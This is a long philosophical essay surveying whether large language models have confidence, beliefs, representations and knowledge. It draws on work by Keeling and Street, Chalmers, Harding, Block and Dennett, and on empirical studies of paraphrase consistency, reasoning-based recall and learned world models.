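Researchers often report how confident a model is in an answer. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that such reports are meant literally, as descriptions of something in the model, and reject two ways of reading them as shorthand. The reports can't just be about the probability of the next token, because researchers ascribe confidence in claims such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, which isn't a claim about tokens. They also can't just be about numbers that users find reliable, because researchers say they want honest models and worry that a model might merely imitate a person whose confidence is well judged. That worry makes sense only if the model could have some confidence of its own that differs from the reported number.

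Mentalists take credences, or degrees of confidence, to be psychological states that help cause behaviour, while behaviourists derive them from an agent's choices. Keeling and Street think that researchers must mean the mentalist kind, since the researchers' evidence comes from reports and repeated answers rather than from choices. They find it plausible that models have such states, but consider the evidence inconclusive. For example, a probe meant to detect truth in a model's activations might instead detect desires that happen to correlate with truth. If models have no credences, every report of a model's credence is false.

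They also doubt the measurements. One method is to ask a question 100 times and treat the share of identical answers as the model's confidence. But that share depends on the temperature $T$, a setting the user chooses. If the network gives "Paris" a score one point higher than "Berlin", and these are the only options, then

$$P(\text{Paris})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/T}}$$

A model might give a particular answer with a probability of 73% at a sampling temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Changing the temperature presumably doesn't change the model's confidence. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, normally 1, and sampling from all the options, but they add that nobody has explained why the resulting frequencies should match a credence.

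The argument about shorthand is a convincing account of what researchers mean, but it helps realists less than it might seem to, because Dennett's ascriptions are literal too. A researcher can sincerely and literally say that a model is confident, and be right because of a pattern in its behavior.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder looked for such a pattern in models' choices, the kind of evidence that Keeling and Street had found missing. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case, three to ask how likely something was and thirteen to ask for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet at given odds.

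If a model acts on a belief, a single number $z$ between 0 and 1 should account for all sixteen answers. For each yes-or-no decision $j$, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\log\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0$$

so a higher $z$ always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated $z$ for new cases from the likelihood questions and used it to predict the decisions, and then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Weaker models did much worse. Replacing $z$ with two numbers brought no detectable improvement. For the best models, predictions also remained accurate in an area and a style of question that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula.

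That is a real pattern by Dennett's standard. The test is demanding, because the formula is too simple to fit just any behaviour. In the best models, asking once for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full estimate. This removes some of Keeling and Street's doubt about asking models how confident they are, if "confident" is meant in the behaviourist sense. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) found strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but could not tell whether their outputs were stable enough to show that the models act on beliefs and desires. The best models now look fairly stable on decisions of this kind.

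However, the number isn't a fixed property of the weights. Smolin and Wilder let two models reason about the same case several times. Which chain of reasoning a model produced accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities it then gave. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether anything inside the models corresponds to $z$.

### Chalmers's quasi-beliefs

Chalmers has made two proposals that differ in how much they require of a model's internal workings. The earlier one, propositional interpretability, adapts a project from the 1970s. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from behaviour. David Lewis gave the interpreter all the physical facts about the stranger. Chalmers replaces these with the computational facts about an AI system, including its weights, activations and training history. The goal is a log of the system's attitudes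 as they occur. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will achieve it.

Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* defines quasi-belief without referring to a system's internals. A system has a quasi-belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with this belief. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers offers the definition only as the meaning of a new term. The landmark network plausibly has this quasi-belief, and someone who thinks real belief requires consciousness can agree. Chalmers ascribes quasi-beliefs to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the model in the abstract, which fits the finding that beliefs shift with the reasoning a model has just produced.

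*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains why the step from quasi-belief to belief is harder for language models than for animals. Language models learned from human writing to produce what believers produce, whereas an animal in pain did not learn its behaviour by copying creatures in pain. Imitation is therefore a rival explanation of the models' behaviour. This does not count against quasi-beliefs, because a perfect imitation of a believer is by definition interpretable as a believer. The new term lets research continue while the dispute about real belief stays open, as Chalmers wants.

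### Explaining and compressing

A description can be short without explaining anything. A railway timetable compresses thousands of arrivals, but it doesn't make the trains run. If "the model believes that the tower is in Paris" is just a short description of the model's answers, it seems odd to say the model gives those answers because of the belief.

Chalmers's defence is that even a perfect explanation from the algorithm alone may miss generalisations and leave out the system's reasons. This has some force, because much of what we want from an explanation is information about what would have happened in other circumstances. Someone who traces every multiplication for one prompt about the Eiffel Tower will not learn from it that a differently worded prompt would have produced the same answer. From the belief ascription, they could infer this and also what the model would advise a tourist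 to do.

The comparison with centres of gravity shows what is still missing. For a body whose parts have masses $m_i$ and positions $x_i$, the centre lies at

$$\bar{x}=\frac{\sum_i m_i x_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

and physicists can prove that in uniform gravity the pull on the parts has the same turning effect as the whole weight acting at that point. The proof covers chairs, bridges and people, and explains why the abstraction works. Nobody has a comparable proof that a network whose answers have fitted a belief so far will continue to fit it. The horse classifier that relied on a watermark fitted "it knows what horses look like" throughout its test. McAllister notes that Dennett recognised the need to distinguish real patterns from spurious ones, and a pattern's success on past data can't always do this.

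A belief ascription can explain why a model gives the same answer to many different prompts, but it can't explain why the model has that regularity, and Dennett never claimed that it could.

### Same pattern, different insides

If the pattern covers only answers to prompts, Dennett has to accept that two systems that fit exactly the same pattern know the same things. Davies's two readers would then have the same beliefs about pronunciation, even though Syst has 15 letter-sound components and List has 125 separate connections.

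But on Dennett's view, the pattern can include more than the answers a system gives in one session, because how it responds to correction is also behaviour. If a teacher changes the sound of an initial "b" by correcting one string, Syst may change its pronunciation of all 25 strings that begin with that letter, while List changes only the one. Different descriptions therefore best predict the two systems over a longer period, and Dennett can say that they differ in what they believe. On this broader interpretation, he agrees with Evans and Davies in most of the cases they used against purely behavioural accounts.

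Davies and Dennett still disagree about C, the speaker with the copying device, who learns, forgets and revises exactly as someone with a state for each word would, but answers each question from a separate memory cell. Davies would deny that C tacitly knows what each word means, while Dennett would see no difference between C and anyone else. The difference would matter to an engineer as soon as somebody opened C up and altered one cell. A realist can say that this reveals what C knew all along. Dennett would say that it damages C's machinery, and that C's beliefs before and after the damage are whatever best predicts C's behavior at the time.

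## When an internal state has content and when it counts as knowledge

A single internal state may help produce all of a language model's answers about where the Eiffel Tower is. That would not settle what the state represents or whether having it amounts to knowing where the tower is.

### How a state comes to be about something

Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a long tradition of explaining representation in these terms. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a standard measure, the amount by which a state $R$ reduces uncertainty about a feature $z$:

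$$I(R;z)=H(z)-H(z\mid R)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, or average uncertainty. If half of the landmark network's prompts concern the Eiffel Tower and half the Brandenburg Gate, the entropy of the landmark is one bit. A unit that is active for 90% of the tower prompts and 10% of the gate prompts reduces this to about 0.47 bits, so it carries about 0.53 bits of information about the landmark.

A state can carry information about something without representing it. A tan carries information about sunlight but doesn't represent it, and Yetman points out that a map of Toronto likewise carries information about the ink available at the printing factory. Equating representation with carrying information also makes error hard to explain. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict notion of information, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. If a state could represent only the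 information it carried in this sense, it could never misrepresent the Brandenburg Gate as being in Paris.

Theories that base content on function allow an internal state to be wrong. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because animals whose hearts pumped blood survived, and a failing heart still has that function. Similarly, if a state became established in training because it tracked where landmarks are, it can still have the function of tracking them when it represents one as being in the wrong city.

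A language model's functions should be easier to identify than an animal's, because engineers know what they trained the model to do. But Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that developers first train a model to predict text and then tune it for other objectives. If the landmark state got its function from predicting text, it may represent only that the word "Paris" tends to follow "Eiffel Tower". Some philosophers whom Harding discusses think that tuning gives models tasks that involve the world, in which case the state could be about the tower.

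Other theories base content on matching structure. Distances and directions on a map correspond to those in the city, and travellers rely on this correspondence. Yetman describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 numerical colour codes with their names, all from a limited part of the spectrum, and asked it to name codes from a different part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. The model scored 36% when they changed every pairing but preserved the relations between the colours, and 13% when they paired codes and names at random. The model probably hadn't seen the changed pairs in training, so it seems to have used the structure of the colour space.

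The philosopher Nicholas Shea combines these ideas. In his view, many explanations in cognitive science rely on internal states that correlate with or correspond to something in the world, and that a system uses to perform a function. Natural selection and learning help explain why such systems exist. The landmark state would represent the tower's location only if it correlated with or corresponded to that location, and the network used that relation to do what training had shaped it to do.

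### Harding's three conditions

Harding doesn't choose between the theories. She takes conditions that many of them share and turns them into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular, if it meets three conditions:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
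3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for some input.

To test for information, researchers train a probe for the property and try it on new inputs. If the probe's average error is $L$, measured in bits as cross-entropy loss, then

$$I(Z;h)\ge H(Z)-L$$

where $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activations. With one bit of uncertainty and an average error of 0.3 bits, the activations must carry at least 0.7 bits.

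To test whether a model uses information about a property, researchers have to change its activations. They remove that information, leave the rest alone, and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, a model might continue "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If the intervention brings both to 50%, the model was using information about whether the subject was singular. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, it is still treating the subject as singular, and the intervention has probably disturbed something else.

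Nobody knows exactly how the later layers of a model read its activations. A probe might read a property from one direction while the later layers read it from another, so erasing the probe's direction would not change the output. Harding therefore requires an intervention to reduce the information available to every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers. Probes for other properties, such as the grammatical structure of the sentence, should give roughly the same predictions after the intervention. No experiment can check every probe and every property, so she treats her definitions as ideals that experiments approximate.

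Her example of misrepresentation is an imagined mistake by BERT, a language model from 2018, which classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb, and tests this by altering the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, while keeping other properties fixed. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word. If the landmark network places the Brandenburg Gate in Paris, engineers could run the same test by correcting the state for the gate's city and checking whether the answer becomes "Berlin".

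Even if the state passed all three tests, it might represent only words about the gate rather than the gate itself. Harding can set that question aside because she specifies the model's task in advance and discusses mostly linguistic properties.

### Maps that mislead and maps that don't

Yetman accepts conditions on information and use close to Harding's, but rejects the one on misrepresentation. Harding wants misrepresentation to help explain a model's failures. Yetman replies that a system can fail with an accurate representation and succeed with an inaccurate one. Someone who systematically misreads the compass on an accurate map of Toronto will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do fine by staying on them.

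Both examples are convincing, but they don't refute Harding's condition, which requires only that error be possible. The second map is wrong about the side streets even if nobody drives there. Realists have good reason to keep the condition, because without the possibility of error it is hard to say how representing a location differs from merely varying with it.

Yetman also worries that the condition would exclude knowledge, since nobody can know something false. But a state that counts as knowledge could have been false in other circumstances. If the Eiffel Tower had been moved to Lyon overnight, a person's belief that it was in Paris would have become false without any change in the person.

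A system can represent something without having tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. Yetman describes a translation table that groups words by the pairs of letters they contain. "Kitty" shares the pairs "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the table translates both as "chaton", although it has no entry for "kitty". Yetman argues that such groups represent features of the input, in this case its spelling. By the same reasoning, the machine that answers from the nearest of 1,000 stored prompts may represent features of those prompts, although its answers have no shared cause specific to the Eiffel Tower.

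### The rat that avoids poison

Wright retells Evans's example of a rat that avoids a food after getting sick from it. We might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but avoiding the food is the only thing it does with this supposed belief. A person with the same belief might keep the food from her family, serve it to them, take a little every day to build up resistance, or take enough to be too ill for an appointment she wanted to miss. Evans described such a belief as at the service of many projects, because what the believer does depends on what else she believes and wants. Wright adds that we might begin to take the rat's beliefs seriously if it started putting the food in the experimenter's tea.

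Evans denied that tacit knowledge of a semantic axiom is belief, because it only helps a speaker interpret sentences. For example, a German speaker can use her knowledge of what "Paris ist alt" means to inform someone or to lie, but she can't use her tacit knowledge of the axiom for "Paris" in these ways. John Campbell objected that some ordinary knowledge, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*, also has few uses. Wright answers that people can express explicit knowledge in many ways, including agreement, silence and sarcastic denial, depending on what they want.

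The philosopher Stephen Stich drew a related distinction in 1978. A linguist might believe that if English has a certain rule, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken, and her own language system might use that rule. If she believed that English had the rule, she would conclude that Chomsky was mistaken, but the state in her language system doesn't lead her to this conclusion. Stich called such states inferentially isolated because they contribute to very few of a person's inferences.

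The toy landmark network resembles the rat because its state for the Eiffel Tower can only help it output "Paris". A large language model acts much more like a believer, since it can use the tower's location to plan a trip, write a deliberately false travel guide, or work out which country's emergency number a visitor needs. But a realist would also want to know whether one state serves all these purposes. Researchers can investigate this by changing the state or retraining the model.

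### Rules without concepts

Davies also argued that people can tacitly know a rule without having the concepts they would need to state it. For example, the English spelling rule for doubling a consonant, as in "fitting" but not "crediting", depends on which syllable is stressed. A child could have a mechanism that doubles consonants in the right words without having the concept of a stressed syllable. If she had the concept, she could use it in other thoughts, such as wondering whether two words have the same stress pattern. The spelling mechanism doesn't give her this ability. Philosophers call the content of such states non-conceptual.

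Researchers can read too much into the sentence they use to label a model's internal state. When they label a state "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", they use their own concepts of a tower and a city. The model might not have those concepts, even if the state carries this fact. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the model can combine the same elements in many other ways.

John Searle denied that rules like these are mental states. He held that an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious, and that the rules of grammar Chomsky describes cannot. In Searle's view, there are only brain processes that work as if they followed rules. He also argued that mental states present things under a particular aspect. A person can want water without wanting H₂O, and Searle thought that a description of neurons could not capture this difference.

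Davies can reply that his claim is about causal structure and doesn't require tacit knowledge to be mental in Searle's sense. The difference between Syst and List is real whether or not either reader could become conscious of it. The point about water and H₂O is harder to answer, because Davies's mirroring condition can't distinguish an axiom about John from one about John's birth certificate. He needs a theory of content to make such distinctions.

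The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker objected to ascribing knowledge to parts of a person. They argued that a person knows things but her brain doesn't, much as an aeroplane flies but its engines don't. Davies's account can accommodate this objection, because he can ascribe tacit knowledge to the speaker while holding that the causes that make the ascription true are in her components. Similarly, researchers who say that a neuron "knows" where the Eiffel Tower is should instead say that the model knows, if anything does.

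Bennett and Hacker also think that knowledge is a kind of ability, not an inner state. Davies can answer them only by defending tacit knowledge as a technical notion that helps explain people's abilities, not as knowledge in the everyday sense.

### Standards for belief in a language model

Many philosophers think that knowledge requires belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when an internal state of a language model is enough like a belief to count as one. They look for a way the model marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and uses these marks to produce its output. They propose four standards, each of which a model can meet to varying degrees.

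Accuracy requires the marks to be mostly correct on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Coherence requires them to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a statement is reworded, so "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same mark as "The dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity requires that researchers can read the marks the same way across different subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use requires the marks to play the role of beliefs in producing the output. For example, a model might recommend an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers shift its mark for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use.

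Accuracy alone is a weak standard because many other properties coincide with truth in a given set of sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein previously tested probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences with "not", such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence alone isn't enough either, because a model could coherently mark sentences by whether most Westerners believe them.

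Testing whether a model uses an internal state is especially hard when the state is a belief, because a belief's effects depend on the model's aims. True beliefs help both a model that aims to inform people and one that aims to deceive them, but the two models write different things. Evans found the same flexibility in human belief, and it makes a belief harder to identify from any single output.

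Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity is a pragmatic standard, meant to make the representation useful to researchers. A realist needn't require it, because a state that carries the tower's location could cause all the model's answers about the tower even if the model marked arithmetic statements differently. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though it would lack a single belief-like representation.

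They chose to look inside models partly because they doubted that behaviour could reveal stable beliefs. Researchers can test people's beliefs by offering them bets, but models cannot collect winnings. Smolin and Wilder have since weakened that doubt by finding that a single number predicts many of a capable model's decisions in a given case. Looking inside is still useful for finding out what produces those decisions.

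### Five definitions of knowledge

A model could meet all four of these standards without any justification for its beliefs. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) considered what else knowledge might require. They adapted five philosophical definitions to language models and asked researchers how much they agreed with a short statement of each. Of the 105 respondents, about half identified as philosophers and 36% as computer scientists.

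| Requirement for knowing a fact | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| A true belief, consistent with the system's other beliefs and their consequences | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| A true belief with a justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| The fact is in the system's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| A true belief that comes from intellectual virtue, or aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
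| A belief that leads to correct predictions about relevant matters | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Of the philosophers, 11% said that language models know things now and 54% said that they don't. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no, a difference of about one person. More respondents in both groups said that language models could know things in theory, with 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists saying yes.

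The virtue-based definition, which makes knowledge depend on how a system arrives at an answer, did best overall. Fierro and colleagues suggest testing it by distinguishing the mechanisms a model uses to recall facts from those it uses to guess. This somewhat favours a realist account of knowledge. The definition closest to an instrumentalist reading, based on correct predictions, was unpopular with philosophers, but Fierro and colleagues say the word "useful" in their survey may have misled people about this definition.

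The result for the "knowledge bank" definition is also hard to interpret. Fierro and colleagues derive the definition from Timothy Williamson's view that knowledge cannot be analysed into simpler parts such as belief and justification. But someone can accept that view without thinking that a mind or a model contains a separate store of facts.

A model can meet one of these definitions of knowledge and fail another. Fierro and colleagues asked a small Llama 3 model whether platypuses are mammals, and it correctly answered yes. It also answered that platypuses have fur and lay eggs, but that mammals don't lay eggs. Taken strictly, these answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model fails the definition based on consistent true beliefs. They think it meets the definition based on correct predictions, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is right in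 most cases, and the one based on justification, because it gave a correct step-by-step explanation.

The verdict on consistency seems too harsh. People often say "mammals don't lay eggs" as a generalisation that allows exceptions, just as they say "birds fly" while knowing about penguins. The verdict on justification may be too generous, since the model could have produced a good explanation that had nothing to do with why it said yes. A realist would want evidence that the facts in the explanation helped cause the answer.

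### Accepting the state and using the word

Yetman argues that language models have representations in a demanding sense, but remains neutral on whether any of them amount to knowledge. A realist about internal states could go further and deny that they do, perhaps because the model has no justification for its belief about the tower's location, or lacks the concepts of a tower and a city. Finding a single state that carries the location and causes all the model's answers about it would not refute either objection.

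An instrumentalist can use "know" more freely. In *From task structures to world models* (2023), Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities with language and other tasks. They suggest that this may be a new kind of knowledge, contrast it with people's "worldly" knowledge, and ask how far a language model's abilities draw on a structured model of the world. Using a world model is demanding, so a system may give up some of its benefits to do common tasks more efficiently. Someone who ascribes only instrumental knowledge can leave researchers to work out how far a language model relies on one.

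An instrumentalist still has to use "believes" and "knows" in a way that predicts well. If we say that a rat believes the food is poisonous, we correctly predict that it will avoid the food, but we also expect it to keep the food from its young. If it doesn't, the ascription is misleading even on the instrumentalist reading. Likewise, it is misleading to say that a model knows where the Eiffel Tower is if it reliably answers "Paris" when asked but accepts an itinerary with a ten-minute walk from the tower to the Colosseum. An instrumentalist should then say only that the model knows the answer to the quiz question.

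## Evidence from behaviour

When we say that a model knows where the Eiffel Tower is, we mean more than that it can answer "Paris" in a quiz. Instrumentalists hold that enough tests of this broader ability would settle whether the model knows. For realists, the same tests are evidence about the internal causes of the model's behaviour, and this evidence can be strong but never conclusive.

### What the whole ability includes

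Dummett's account needs only behavioural evidence, because he held that any knowledge we ascribe must be able to show in use. He applied this to machines in a passage quoted in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. If a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, Dummett wrote, we could attribute implicit knowledge of a theory of meaning to it "with as much right as to a human speaker", however different its mechanisms were from a human's.

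For a fact like the tower's location, the ability has at least four parts. The model should give the same answer however someone words the question, even without naming the tower. It should infer related facts, such as that a visitor needs euros. It should use the fact in tasks that don't ask for it, such as planning a trip. And it should respond to conflicting claims, by pointing out the error in a guidebook that puts the tower in Lyon and by revising its related answers if given convincing evidence that the tower has moved.

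We also have to say when the ability should show. Block distinguishes a disposition, which links inputs directly to outputs, from a capacity, which links them only when the system is in a suitable internal state. Someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid loses the disposition to answer questions but keeps the capacity. Likewise, a model trained to refuse all questions about landmarks might still have the capacity to answer them.

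### A machine that stores every conversation

Block argued that even a perfect capacity for sensible conversation isn't enough for intelligence. In his example, programmers list every conversation two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next sentence. After the person replies, the machine does the same with conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. According to Block, this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and the only intelligence it shows is that of its programmers.

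The same argument applies to knowledge. The machine would pass tests of all four parts of the ability, including the handling of errors. Because each search covers the whole conversation, the machine would respond sensibly after someone told it that the tower was now in Lyon. Dennett could distinguish Syst from List by correcting them and watching what changed, but an hour of typed conversation would not reveal that Block's machine was a lookup table. However, the machine does not meet Davies's condition for tacit knowledge of where the tower is, because its answers come from separate entries.

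If the machine knows nothing, no purely behavioural account of knowledge can be correct. It doesn't follow that knowledge requires a mechanism like ours. Block imagines Martians who behave as we do but process information very differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up stored replies, are incompatible with intelligence.

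McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, denies that the machine is obviously unintelligent. Nobody would have to invent the replies, because a program could automatically convert a working computational model of a mind into a table. McDermott argues that if we ascribed mental states to the original model, we should ascribe them to the table too. This answers the remark about the programmers well, but it doesn't help on Davies's account, because the conversion removes the shared causes. Anyone who recorded Syst's pronunciation of all 125 strings and stored each one separately would have built List. An instrumentalist can accept that the table knows where the tower is, so the example shows what instrumentalism commits one to but doesn't refute it.

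### Whether the table's size matters

Block's machine would need an enormous table. He supposes that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them, which gives

$$(10^{15})^{100}=10^{1500}$$

possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott reports a reply by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who say that an impossible machine matters only if we are defining thought. A practical test has to work only in the actual world.

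Block is attacking a definition, so his machine only needs to be logically possible. He also considers changing the definition to require that a system produce its replies without an explosive search. He points out that this puts a condition on the internal processing and so abandons the purely behavioural account.

Dummett's account concerns what knowledge consists in, so the example counts against it however large the table is. But size matters when we want evidence about an actual network. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each holds $1.6\times10^{13}$ bits, far too few to store a separate entry for each of $10^{47}$ prompts. If it answers a fair sample of those prompts correctly, it must use some of the same machinery for different prompts. Millière and Buckner add that language models can memorise only a limited amount and produce text that was absent from their training data.

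The argument from size is much weaker for a single fact. People probably ask where the Eiffel Tower is in a few hundred common ways, and a model could easily store all of those. A machine that answers from the nearest of 1,000 stored prompts is also small, and Block himself suggested a hybrid of stored conversations and simple tricks. We can rule out a complete table because of its size, but we can't tell from size whether a model works by landmark, by country or by resemblance to its training data.

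### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate this with Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but makes mistakes in bad light. Someone could also perform well without the competence, by memorising which vases were genuine or, if the genuine vases happened to be in the best condition, by judging condition alone.

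Clever Hans, a famous horse, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to unintentional cues from its handler. Grzankowski's *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (2024) uses this case to criticise researchers who give language models tests designed for children and animals. When a child passes such a test, we have independent reasons to think that the child's brain works much like an adult's. We have no such reasons for a language model, which has also trained on a vast amount of human writing. If this is right, even our everyday inferences from what people do to what they know rely partly on assumptions about their inner workings.

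### When a model has a capability

Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and weights. They treat everything else about a test, including the wording of the prompt and the method of choosing outputs, as background conditions. Reliable success under some set of background conditions isn't enough to show that a model can do a task. For example, a prompt could tell a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then ask for the sum of 23 and 34. The model would give the correct answer without adding the numbers.

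They therefore propose that a model can do a task if and only if there are background conditions $B$ in which the following holds reliably:

$$\text{the model attempts the task under } B \;\Rightarrow\; \text{it succeeds}$$

An output counts as an attempt if the best explanation of it is that it is directed at the task. Researchers can test this by checking whether the output changes when they alter something relevant and stays the same when they alter something irrelevant. If they change 34 to 35 in a sum and the model still outputs 57, it wasn't attempting to add. In a question about the Eiffel Tower, replacing the tower with the Brandenburg Gate should change the answer, and rewording the question shouldn't. A model that consistently put the Eiffel Tower in Lyon could pass this test even though its answer is wrong.

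The definition has a gap, because a model that never attempts a task can't fail at it. Harding and Sharadin discuss a model whose training prevents it from ever trying to produce hate speech. It seems to have lost the ability, though one might still think it would succeed if it tried. They suggest also requiring that some action the model is likely to take would lead to success.

They acknowledge that their behavioural test can't distinguish two capabilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions, and that finding the best explanation of an output may require looking inside the model.

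### Facts that have to be drawn out

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models on simple factual questions that need no step-by-step working. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering gave correct answers that were practically unreachable without it. One reason is that a model may write down related facts that help it retrieve the answer. If it invents some of those facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

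*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports a similar effect on a larger scale. It tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and separated the facts a model had encoded from those it could recall directly. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It helped most with obscure facts and with questions that reversed the direction in which a fact is usually stated.

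On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model that succeeds reliably once reasoning is switched on already had the knowledge, because switching on reasoning changes only the background conditions. A useful check is whether the method of eliciting the answer could have supplied it. Suppose an obscure monument might be in any of 1,000 cities. Choosing the right one takes $\log_2 1000$, or about 10, bits of information. An instruction to think before answering, worded identically for every monument, contains none of this information. If the model then does much better than guessing, the information must have come from its weights. A leading question such as "It's in Paris, isn't it?" would itself supply the answer.

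The same check works for light training. Engineers could train a model briefly on the locations of 100 monuments and then ask about others. The model might learn from the examples how to answer such questions, but not where the other monuments are. Harding and Sharadin regard success after a very small amount of training as indirect evidence that the ability was already there. This evidence is more convincing for arbitrary facts than for skills, since a model that can add after training on a hundred worked sums might have learned to add from them.

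A model can have the information needed to work out a fact without having stored the fact itself. A person who has forgotten which city a monument is in may remember that it stands near the Louvre and infer the city. An instrumentalist can say that the model knows a monument's location if it can reason before answering. A realist needs to find out whether the model already had a state carrying that location or assembled the answer from other facts, and the model's output is the same in both cases.

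### Consistency across wordings

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,781 questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They used a language model to paraphrase each question and discarded paraphrases that were too close to the original or changed its meaning. They made the models' outputs deterministic so that differences in the answers came from the wording rather than chance.

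Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than 5%, but the answers to individual questions were much less stable. For up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across the wordings. Up to 47% of paraphrase sets produced conflicting results.

The factual tests also allowed a model to decline to answer, and some of these changes were between declining and answering wrongly. On one test, GPT-3.5's grade changed for 21.8% of questions. It was right on 9.1% of the original questions and, by majority, on 6.8%, so its grade could have changed to or from correct on at most 15.9%. On the other 5.9% or more, it must have switched between a wrong answer and declining.

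Faghih and colleagues treat success on at least one wording as an approximate upper limit on a model's latent knowledge, and success on every wording as reliable knowledge. The upper limit may be too generous where guessing is easy. A model with an independent 10% chance of guessing correctly on each of ten wordings would succeed at least once with probability

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx0.65$$

For an obscure name or date, where a lucky guess is very unlikely, one correct answer is much better evidence.

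The newest models in this study, GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, are well behind today's best. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models are typically more consistent, though gaps remain. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) used a harsher test than ordinary rewording. It trained a system to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but are likely to expose unstable answers, and it found unstable answers in several models.

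An instrumentalist can use these results directly to decide what knowledge to ascribe to a model. It may be accurate to say that a model knows a fact when asked about it in the usual ways. A realist learns less from the results. A model may answer inconsistently because it processes each wording separately, or because some wordings fail to activate a state that the others activate. It may answer consistently because it has such a state, or because it has stored answers to enough prompts.

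### From orbits to forces

Rules that give the same answers on one task can give different answers on another. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later derived those orbits from laws of motion and gravity that also apply to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model that predicts orbits also learns new tasks as if it had acquired Newton's laws.

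Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples, in which the outputs were simple functions of Newtonian quantities such as the planets' relative positions and velocities. After training the model separately on each dataset, they compared its predictions for new orbits. If the model had organised what it learned around Newtonian quantities, it should have made similar predictions for orbits where those quantities were similar. Instead, it often made different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

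They also trained the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force. The correct law is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. They used software to search for a formula that fitted the model's predictions and got a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of them, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. When they gave a simple comparison method the true masses and positions, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

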